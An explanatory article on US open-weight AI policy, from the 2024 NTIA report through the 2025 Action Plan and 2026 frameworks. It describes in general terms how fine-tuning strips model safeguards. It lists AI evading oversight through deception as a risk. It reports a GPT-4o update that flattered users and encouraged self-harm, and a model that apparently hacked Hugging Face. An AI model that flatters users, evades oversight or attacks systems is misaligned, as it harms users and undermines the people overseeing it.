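# United States policy on open-weight AI models: the 2024 NTIA report and what followed

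## Open model weights and the 2024 federal inquiry

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised President Joe Biden not to restrict the publication of powerful models' weights, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting it later. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged open models, partly in response to Chinese releases. Critics of both policies think the most capable models need firmer limits before their weights are published.

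### Weights, open weights and open source

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and the weights are numbers used in those calculations. In training, a developer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the developer's goals. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. But anyone can copy the resulting weights, and, as NTIA (2024) pointed out when it launched its inquiry, a person who has them does not need to train the model from scratch.

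Developers of closed models do not release the weights. People use these models through a website, or programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer returns only the output. With an open-weight model, users download the weights, often from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and run the model on their own or rented computers.

Politicians and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that anyone is free to use for any purpose, study, modify and share. To make this possible, the developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold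 data it cannot share, but must still describe them in full. Most open-weight releases fall well short because they come without training code or data, and some, like Meta's Llama models, also carry restrictive licences.

Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA during the inquiry, put air quotes around "open source" and told his audience that part of their "collective homework" was to make such terms more precise (Davidson, 2023, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*).

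### What publication changes

The inquiry's report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), starts from three practical consequences of releasing weights. People who disagree about everything that follows largely accept these three points.

Anyone with the weights can change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, such as text in a language missing from the original training data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Other techniques, such as merging several models into one, need no new data. The same methods can remove safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with malware, a user can train it to stop refusing and then share the result. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, because they sit outside the model and the user can leave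 them out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's protections, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

Users can also get past the safeguards on closed models, either with prompts known as "jailbreaks" or through the fine-tuning APIs that some providers sell. But the provider of a closed model still controls access to it, and can screen customers' training data or mix in examples that reinforce safe behaviour. NTIA found that these countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are released.

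The developer also can no longer recall the model or see what people do with it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but copies keep circulating. Some releases never depended on a host. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

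Finally, users can run the model without sharing their data with its developer. That matters to hospitals and banks, which hold records they may be unable or unwilling to send to an outside company. It also means nobody can monitor for misuse the way an API operator can. NTIA added a qualification, often missing from the later debate, that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres than on private machines, which affects how much takedown requests and other legal tools can achieve. Releasing a small model that fits on a laptop is therefore probably closer to "irreversible" than releasing one that needs a rack of expensive chips, though even with the large model nobody can be sure of reaching every copy.

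Access to the weights also lets outside researchers look inside the model, which they cannot do through a chat window. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

Several forms of release fall between closed and open. Under structured access, a developer gives different people different levels of access, so vetted researchers might get the weights while the public gets only an API. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, leaving time at each stage for problems to surface. A developer can also split a model, keeping some layers on a server while the rest run on the user's device. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and nobody yet knows how much harder that gets as the hidden share grows.

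Staged release is the most obvious way to address the irreversibility of releasing model weights, but there is little sign that developers use it. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and found no mention of staged deployment. They acknowledge that a developer might have staged a release without documenting it.

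### Executive Order 14110

Federal policy on open weights began with an executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, Executive Order 14110 on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to meet conditions on how its developer built it and on what it could do. It had to be a general model, trained on broad data and useful in a wide range of contexts, with at least "tens of billions of parameters" (weights are the main kind of parameter). It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's order gave three examples of such dangers:

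- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model that met these conditions still counted even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous use. This is the right approach for open-weight models because their safeguards are easy to remove.

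NTIA read the size condition as a floor of 10 billion parameters and admitted that many highly capable open-weight models were smaller than that, which put them outside the inquiry's formal scope. It expected the problem to grow, because better training methods let small models do what only larger ones could before. It is less clear how NTIA applied the danger condition. It called Mixtral 8x7b a dual-use foundation model, yet it also found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did. Mixtral might have qualified on cyber grounds, but NTIA seems to have applied the size test more readily than the danger test.

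Under section 4.2 of Biden's order, companies building dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Section 4.6, on open weights, placed no limits on publishing them. Biden noted there that publication could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back with recommendations. The consultation was to cover the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including safety research, and possible voluntary,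 regulatory and international ways to manage both.

### The consultation

The inquiry went to NTIA because section 4.6 of Biden's order assigned it to the Assistant Secretary of Commerce who runs that agency. NTIA, created in 1978, is by statute the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, and it manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum. It had no power to regulate AI models. It could recommend restrictions, but the president, Congress or an agency with the legal authority would have had to impose them.

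Davidson opened the consultation on 13 December 2023 at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington. He described two fears the inquiry had to weigh. A venture capitalist had recently told him, "You don't open source the Manhattan Project", which he thought was an extreme way to put a real concern. Others had warned him about what would happen to competition if a handful of companies controlled the most important models.

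NTIA launched its request for comment on 21 February 2024, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) five days later. It contained nine questions, most with many sub-questions. NTIA first asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean. It conceded that neither term had a clear or agreed definition, and asked whether "widely available" could be defined by a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or one million entities. It also asked how long it takes for an open model to match a newly deployed closed one, a question that later became central to its recommendations.

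In much of the rest of the notice, NTIA asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of closed models and other software, and what public weights add for competition, research, safety and national security. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public, how reliably, and at what cost. Other questions were whether hosting sites should carry models that fail safety standards, who should write those standards, and whether the amount of computing used in training, such as the order's 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is a useful threshold in the long term.

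Commenters had 30 days, until 27 March. Six days before the deadline, Davidson spoke at a second public event, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, Davidson (2024) described two lessons the agency had drawn so far. The first was that there is a "gradient of openness" rather than a binary choice between open and closed, which allows more policy options. The second was that policymakers should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to the risks already posed by closed models and widely available information.

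NTIA received 332 written comments, some of which favoured limits on release. It published its report on 30 July 2024. According to Fortune (2024), this was the first report in which the US government examined the dispute between open and closed developers. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended a standing programme to monitor the risks.

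### Revocation

The Biden order that led to the report lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with other orders and memoranda on a list of 78 in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

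Trump did not name the NTIA report in either order. The report fell within the review because it was produced under Executive Order 14110, but there was little in it to rescind because its recommendations had never been binding. Revoking that order ended the presidential mandate behind the report, and the president was no longer awaiting NTIA's advice on the subject. The definition of a dual-use foundation model no longer had official force, and the reporting duties in section 4.2 no longer had a basis. The report remained a public analysis that later administrations could use or ignore.

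Part of the older approach has since returned in voluntary form. Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, which is a kind of staged release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, and that Trump's order stops short of licensing.

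The American policy debate since 2023 has included three positions on open weights. Supporters of monitoring, which NTIA proposed, want the government to allow publication for now, keep measuring what open and closed models can do, and be ready to restrict releases if the evidence warrants it. Supporters of promotion, including the Trump administration in its Action Plan, want the government to encourage open models because they believe American open weights spread innovation and influence. Supporters of limits argue that the most capable models need safety testing or restrictions before their weights are published, because nobody can take a release back.

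## The NTIA's case for monitoring open models

NTIA's case for monitoring begins with a comparison. If a closed model or a search engine helps someone write a phishing email just as well as an open-weight model does, the email is no reason to restrict open weights. NTIA therefore looked only at marginal risk, and it counted a risk as marginal if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
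2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to be dual-use foundation models (under 10 billion parameters).
3. It comes from models whose weights developers will publish in future, over and above what people can already do with published weights.

The NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. The comparison with already published weights matters only for proposals to restrict publication, because such restrictions cannot undo the release of those weights.

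Most commenters accepted this approach, but it can miss risk that builds up in small steps. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each will look acceptable next to what is already public, even if the total increase over several years is large. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one, but it did not explain how to measure this cumulative risk.

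### Four dangers and the benefits set against them

The risk from weapons of mass destruction did not meet the conditions in 2024, because no model gave more help than the internet. NTIA was more worried about future models, especially ones trained on confidential or carefully selected scientific data, or much better at multi-step reasoning. It was also particularly concerned about biological design tools, AI systems that help scientists design DNA sequences or new organisms. These tools can produce new information, while chatbots mostly pass on what is already available. But information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, because the maker still needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. Marginal risk depends on how much harder it would be to jailbreak a future closed model than to adapt an open one for the same purpose, and NTIA could not say how large that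 difference would be. It weighed these risks against the value of open weights for safety research and outside audits of developers' claims.

NTIA was also unsure how open models would affect cyberattacks. In the near term, it expected them to help attackers most with phishing and other ways of tricking people. Attackers could also use them to write malware, and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, may already have helped some steal login details. But hackers have had free tools for years and may see little reason to switch. Defenders can also use open models to find and fix software flaws, and can keep sensitive security data in-house when they do. NTIA noted, however, that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

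Foreign military use differed from the other risks because American policy was already trying to prevent it. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to slow rivals' AI development, and a rival that downloads an American model avoids much of the cost of training its own. In 2024 many American open models were better than most closed models made in other countries. OpenAI told NTIA that controlling access to its model had helped it disrupt state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT. NTIA also concluded from this case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. It weighed the risk against the benefit to American influence, since the availability of American open models gives other countries less reason to build their own or adopt models from US rivals.

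NTIA's firmest finding of harm was that open models had increased the risk of sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, beyond the risk from closed models and older technology. Providers of closed image generators can block such requests more easily, though the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. The increase also threatened to overwhelm police and online platforms' moderators. The benefits NTIA listed for society, such as cheaper tools for artists and small firms and better testing for bias, come from open models in general and do little to offset this harm.

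This finding fits badly with NTIA's own conditions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the open image generator it discussed, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 10 billion needed to fall within the inquiry's formal scope. No open image generator exceeded that threshold at the time, and NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models. The best evidence of harm therefore came from models outside that scope whose weights were already public, and a limit on large future models would not have affected them.

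NTIA declined to say whether open weights do more good than harm overall, help cyber defence more than attack, or help safety research more than misuse. It argued that models were changing too fast to extrapolate from and that most research covered models that developers had already released. Laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model. NTIA did expect openness to increase both benefits and risks, because more people would find more uses for the technology.

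NTIA's reading of the 2024 evidence is reasonable, but its conclusion depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. NTIA put that burden on those who wanted restrictions, saying the government should consider intervening only when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. Someone equally unsure about the evidence, but more worried that releases can't be reversed, could ask developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

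### Restrict, monitor or promote

One of the three policies NTIA considered was restricting the publication of some weights through bans, export controls, licences or mandatory staged release. Restrictions might keep dangerous biological models from people who could not build their own, and slow rival states. They would also hinder outside research and could push investment and talent abroad. The risks would remain if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. NTIA did not examine the legal questions in detail.

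At the other end, the government could leave developers alone or promote open models through subsidies and purchasing rules. NTIA thought this would help researchers and small businesses most. It doubted that open weights would change competition between the leading developers much, because training a leading model takes so much computing power. It did expect more competition among companies that build products on the models. Its main objection was that a government committed to promotion would find it harder to understand new risks or prepare for them.

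Monitoring would give officials time to hire experts and would let them target specific dangers. It would also cost money and burden companies, especially small ones, and mandatory disclosures could expose trade secrets. NTIA admitted that poorly done monitoring could drain public funds without reducing risk much.

NTIA chose monitoring but combined it with parts of both alternatives. The government could still impose restrictions later, and in the meantime it was to support openness, possibly with subsidies. NTIA also argued that banning releases now would cut off the evidence needed to judge them. This is a fair point about research, though some of that evidence would come from releases that turned out to be mistakes.

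### From evidence to action

The monitoring programme had three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. To collect evidence, the government would study models itself, fund outside research, and encourage audits or, where it had the legal authority, require them. For each risk it would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, and it wanted the test results made public as far as possible.

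Much of this testing would involve closed models. NTIA expected open models to match the best closed ones within months or years, so testing closed models gives early warning of what open models may be able to do. NTIA called such measurements leading indicators. The "policymaking runway" is the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models matching it.

If a closed model becomes able to guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, its developer can restrict access or add safeguards. Officials can use the time before open models catch up to decide whether to limit open models with the same ability or to protect the likely targets. Restrictions cannot remove the ability once an open-weight model has it. A long gap between closed and open models allows time for consultation and perhaps new legislation, while a short one means that officials need their tests,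 legal powers and plans ready in advance. The gap begins when the closed model gains the ability, which may be some time before the government learns of it.

In the evaluation step, officials would estimate how long open models take to match the capabilities of closed ones, compare the indicators with their thresholds, and decide whether the risk justified intervention. They could restrict weights, but NTIA thought other measures would often be more effective, such as better email filters against phishing or controls on dangerous materials.

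The appendix to NTIA's report shows how this might work for one risk, that AI lets more people make a weapon. Evaluators would establish how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. Each combination of answers corresponds to a cell in the table below, which lists the options to consider. "Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API.

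| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
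| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon from materials sold without legal restriction, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the law already heavily regulated the materials that person needed, the government would do nothing. If an average person could make the weapon despite that regulation, the government would restrict the models, presumably because controlling the materials further would achieve little.

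NTIA offered the table only as an illustration. Experts in each field would set the real indicators and thresholds, and the responsible agency could decide against any of the options. The table leaves out a model's benefits and whether the same person could have made the weapon with a search engine, both of which matter elsewhere in NTIA's argument.

### How well the case holds up

The most serious problem, as NTIA acknowledged, was that without better research and monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model had been released. It proposed testing closed models early. This works if open models lag behind closed ones and closed developers give the government access. It works less well if an open model gains a dangerous ability first, or if users fine-tune a model and discover an ability that nobody had tested for. NTIA also suggested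 tracking how fast open models were catching up, which would give some warning that one was about to overtake closed models.

The second problem was that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. NTIA recommended building that capacity by hiring technical specialists, lawyers and social scientists, so its approach depended partly on future budgets and political support. If the government never built that capacity, it would in practice be leaving developers alone.

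The third was how to decide which models to watch. Biden's order used a parameter count, and NTIA showed how quickly such a number goes out of date. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, beat the company's older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet only the older model was large enough to meet the order's size condition. Some biological design tools are smaller still, with only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA proposed using numbers like these as a first filter, then looking at other factors, including the training data, the number of users and the model's measured abilities. This approach is more accurate but harder to write into a rule that a developer can check before training starts.

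Two civil society groups that favour open models welcomed the report. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge praised the plan to expand the government's monitoring capacity and said NTIA had correctly found that many arguments for restriction lacked concrete evidence. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute, quoted in New America's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), approved of the focus on marginal risk and the call for more evidence. Garcia's statement makes the findings sound more favourable to openness than they were, since NTIA had not ruled out restrictions. But NTIA's own *FACT SHEET* (2024) encouraged that reading by presenting the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

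### What the government built

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, does the work closest to NTIA's programme. Under voluntary agreements with major developers, it tests models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration, so it has continued through a change of government. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

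Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second channel, for cyber risks only. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order contains a version of NTIA's thresholds, but crossing one leads only to a voluntary review. It does not mention open weights or direct any agency to measure the runway.

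On 4 August 2026, officials showed AI companies a framework containing the details but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are excluded, citing three people familiar with the policy, who said the review would focus on leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

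NTIA's reasoning supports testing closed models first, because they show what open models will soon be able to do. But NTIA also wanted some models tested before their weights became public, and the August framework omits this. The government therefore reviews closed models but exempts American open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn after release.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without providing equal protection. This is a good argument about the period after release, but it is weaker for the weeks before, when the developer still controls the weights and could fix a problem or decide not to publish.

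The framework would probably have missed Chinese open models in any case, because it depends on companies that want good relations with the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two leading Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Fortune (2026) found that the exemption also worried some American developers of open models, since customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

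The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited American press reports that exempt models might face review if their abilities jumped. That would be close to the kind of threshold NTIA had in mind, but outsiders cannot tell where it would lie. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

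## The case for promoting open models, from Llama to the 2025 Action Plan

NTIA wanted the government to allow open weights while officials watched for danger. Supporters of promotion think open models do enough good that the government should encourage more of them. They had made most of their arguments in comments to NTIA by March 2024, well before the debate turned to China.

### What open release is meant to achieve

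Many commenters stressed competition. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that the cost of computing power pushes the market for closed models towards a few large firms. Open weights let other companies build products without training a model or depending on one supplier. Firms that CDT interviewed complained that providers of closed models kept changing the model, its interface or the terms of service, which made it hard to keep a product stable. CDT also worried that if many employers or lenders relied on the same model, they might all wrongly reject the same person. It did not claim that openness always spreads power. Google strengthened its own position with the open-source projects behind Android and Chrome, although CDT thought Apple and Microsoft would be even harder to dislodge without those projects.

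Hugging Face said that research results can be less reliable when researchers have only an API, because the provider may hide the scores a model gives to possible next words, process inputs and outputs in undisclosed ways, or replace the model in the middle of a study. It argued that the main privacy danger comes from APIs that store what users type, and that running a model locally avoids this. It admitted that public weights can make it slightly easier to extract personal information from the training data.

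Commenters also argued that outsiders find flaws that a developer misses. Meta gave the example of its chatbot BlenderBot 2, which researchers tricked into remembering false information. Meta then made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. This is a good reason to let outsiders study a model. Commenters often compared open models to open-source software, but the comparison is weaker here because people who run open-source software want the patch that closes a security hole, while someone misusing a model has no reason to install the safer version.

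The argument that open models help defend against attacks was fairly abstract in 2024. GitHub (2024), Microsoft's code-sharing site, told NTIA that wide access to models would help society adapt to malicious uses. A concrete case came in July 2026, when a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because providers of closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The case shows that defenders can need a capable model without such restrictions. Closed developers could meet part of that need by giving vetted defenders fuller access, but a company under attack can't always wait for approval.

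Some of these commenters were more careful about risk than the later debate suggests. GitHub conceded that open weights add some risk of malicious use. Governments can build their own models, it reasoned, but individuals and small groups often can't, so a published model may give them something they would otherwise lack. Hugging Face went further and set out when an open model is more dangerous than an API:

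- the attacker needs to fine-tune the model in ways that no API allows;
- the provider of a closed model could easily detect the harmful content automatically;
- the closed model's safeguards withstand basic tricks such as jailbreaks.

NTIA also noted that the marginal risk of open models depends partly on how hard closed models are to jailbreak. An argument for openness that relies on closed models having weak safeguards in 2024 therefore has to be rechecked for each generation of models.

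Most commenters wanted the government to act on evidence of harm and avoid broad restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises many of the submissions. The software company Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA about AI companies that exaggerate the risks of open models to protect themselves from competition. The Initiative's own letter mainly covered its work to define open-source AI, which mattered because of a dispute over Meta's Llama.

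### Llama, and why Meta published it

Meta announced the first LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone posted them online, and copies spread over BitTorrent. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks. They warned of fraud, malware and harassment, and thought Meta should have known that the model would spread.

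Meta responded by opening up further. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free. Meta called the model open source, and the Open Source Initiative objected. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, banned the use of Llama's outputs to improve other language models, and came with a list of prohibited uses. Llama 2 therefore failed the Initiative's requirement that open-source software be usable for any purpose, which GitHub also supported in its comments to NTIA. CDT was more sympathetic to licences that ban harmful uses, and attributed those bans to safety concerns. That defence applies to the list of prohibited uses but not to the 700-million-user clause, which affected only a handful of Meta's largest rivals. When the Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in October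 2024, Meta replied that no single definition existed.

On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA's report, Meta released Llama 3.1. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models on many benchmarks. Meta also dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day that gave public and commercial reasons for openness. The public reasons were much like those above, but he also claimed that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal the weights anyway.

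The commercial reasons were more specific to Meta. Apple's rules had constrained Meta's apps for years, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a rival's AI model in the same way. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, which sells access. Outside developers would also improve tools that Meta used itself. That had already happened with PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI models. According to Meta's comments to NTIA, more than 2,400 contributors had used it for over 150,000 projects by 2022.

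Meta's commercial interest in open models doesn't make the public arguments for them wrong, but it does mean the company would publish its best models only as long as doing so suited its business. Meta had told NTIA that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all" when the next generation could cost more than $1 billion to train. It had already withheld the weights of Audiobox, its speech-generation model, because people might use it to impersonate others.

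In November 2024 news reports revealed that researchers, some of them at Chinese military institutes, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta said that this use broke its rules, and that one outdated model mattered little next to China's huge investment in AI. Meta was probably right that this model mattered little, since it was far behind the frontier, but the breach showed that a licence can do little to prevent misuse once the weights are public. A few days later Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama for military purposes, which its rules had previously barred.

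Meta has since become more selective about what it opens. In April 2025 it published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, without releasing it. That July, a week after the Trump administration published its plan to encourage open models, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened. The company kept publishing smaller and more specialised models, such as SAM 3, which picks out objects in images. But in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its most advanced model and the first from its new superintelligence lab, without releasing the weights, and said only that it hoped to open later versions.

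### How DeepSeek changed the argument

Meta had warned NTIA in March 2024 that American restrictions would leave a gap that other countries would fill. It pointed to models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and to Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. It also recalled that American rules on dealing with Huawei had discouraged US companies from taking part in setting 5G standards, which helped Huawei dominate them.

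The warning looked much stronger after DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. The licence allowed almost any use. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and on several mathematics and coding tests it came close to o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

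R1 weakened the case for restricting American models, because limits on what American companies publish reduce danger only if people can't get a similar model elsewhere, and now they could. Debate in Washington moved from whether open models were safe to which country's models developers around the world would use. If developers were going to build on an open model, supporters of promotion wanted it to be American, so that American companies would set the technical standards and decide how the model handled political questions.

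This reasoning applies to American models that are about as capable as the Chinese ones already available. Its supporters rarely mention that it gives no reason to publish a far more capable model, because that release would itself give everyone a new ability.

### The Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives familiar reasons for encouraging open models. Startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, companies and governments can use them with sensitive data, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It wanted America to have "leading open models founded on American values".

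The administration also wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". This rules out forcing companies to publish their models and leaves little room for stopping them, since the section on open models contains no safety condition. The plan covers monitoring elsewhere, as part of testing frontier models generally. The government's job was to create a "supportive environment" through five recommended actions.

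The first was a better market for computing power. A startup that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to sign a two- or three-year cloud contract, according to Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. Lambert helped write the comments on the plan from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research lab. The administration proposed spot and forward markets like those for commodities, where a small lab could buy a few months of computing or fix a price in advance.

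Two more actions concerned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives academics computing power, data and models. The government was to bring in more resources from technology companies and build a permanent organisation to run it. Lambert welcomed this but noted that NAIRR gives small amounts of computing to many people, while training a leading model takes a huge amount in one place. The fourth action was a new national research and development plan for AI. Under the last, NTIA was to bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

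The section set no budget and no deadlines. The clearest funding came three weeks later, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for scientists, including $75 million from the foundation. The grant runs for five years. The foundation also began looking for an organisation to run NAIRR permanently. The NTIA item seems to have had less effect, since Congress took up a bill in September 2026 to give the Commerce Department much the same task.

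Lambert had expected something like this. He agreed with the plan's reasons for backing open models, but wrote in Interconnects that the executive branch has few ways of its own to distribute money or make rules. The plan's main contribution was to signal to companies and the rest of government that open models were welcome.

### From the plan to the July 2026 letter

Days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In a statement quoted by Awesome Capital (2025), it said that open models made in the US would help "expand democratic AI rails". It kept its most capable models closed, so it could compete for developers who want open weights while still selling access to those models.

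By July 2026 supporters of promoting open models were on the defensive. Chinese labs had just released strong new ones, and the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American technology. On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading closed developers both favoured greater scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thought such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with large companies using safety rules to keep out competitors.

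Two days later a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, as James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, pointed out. They did not all stay away for long:

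| When | Signatories | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, at launch | 25 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent |
| 25 July | At least 32 | OpenAI and Google join |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon among the signatories |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Anthropic still absent |

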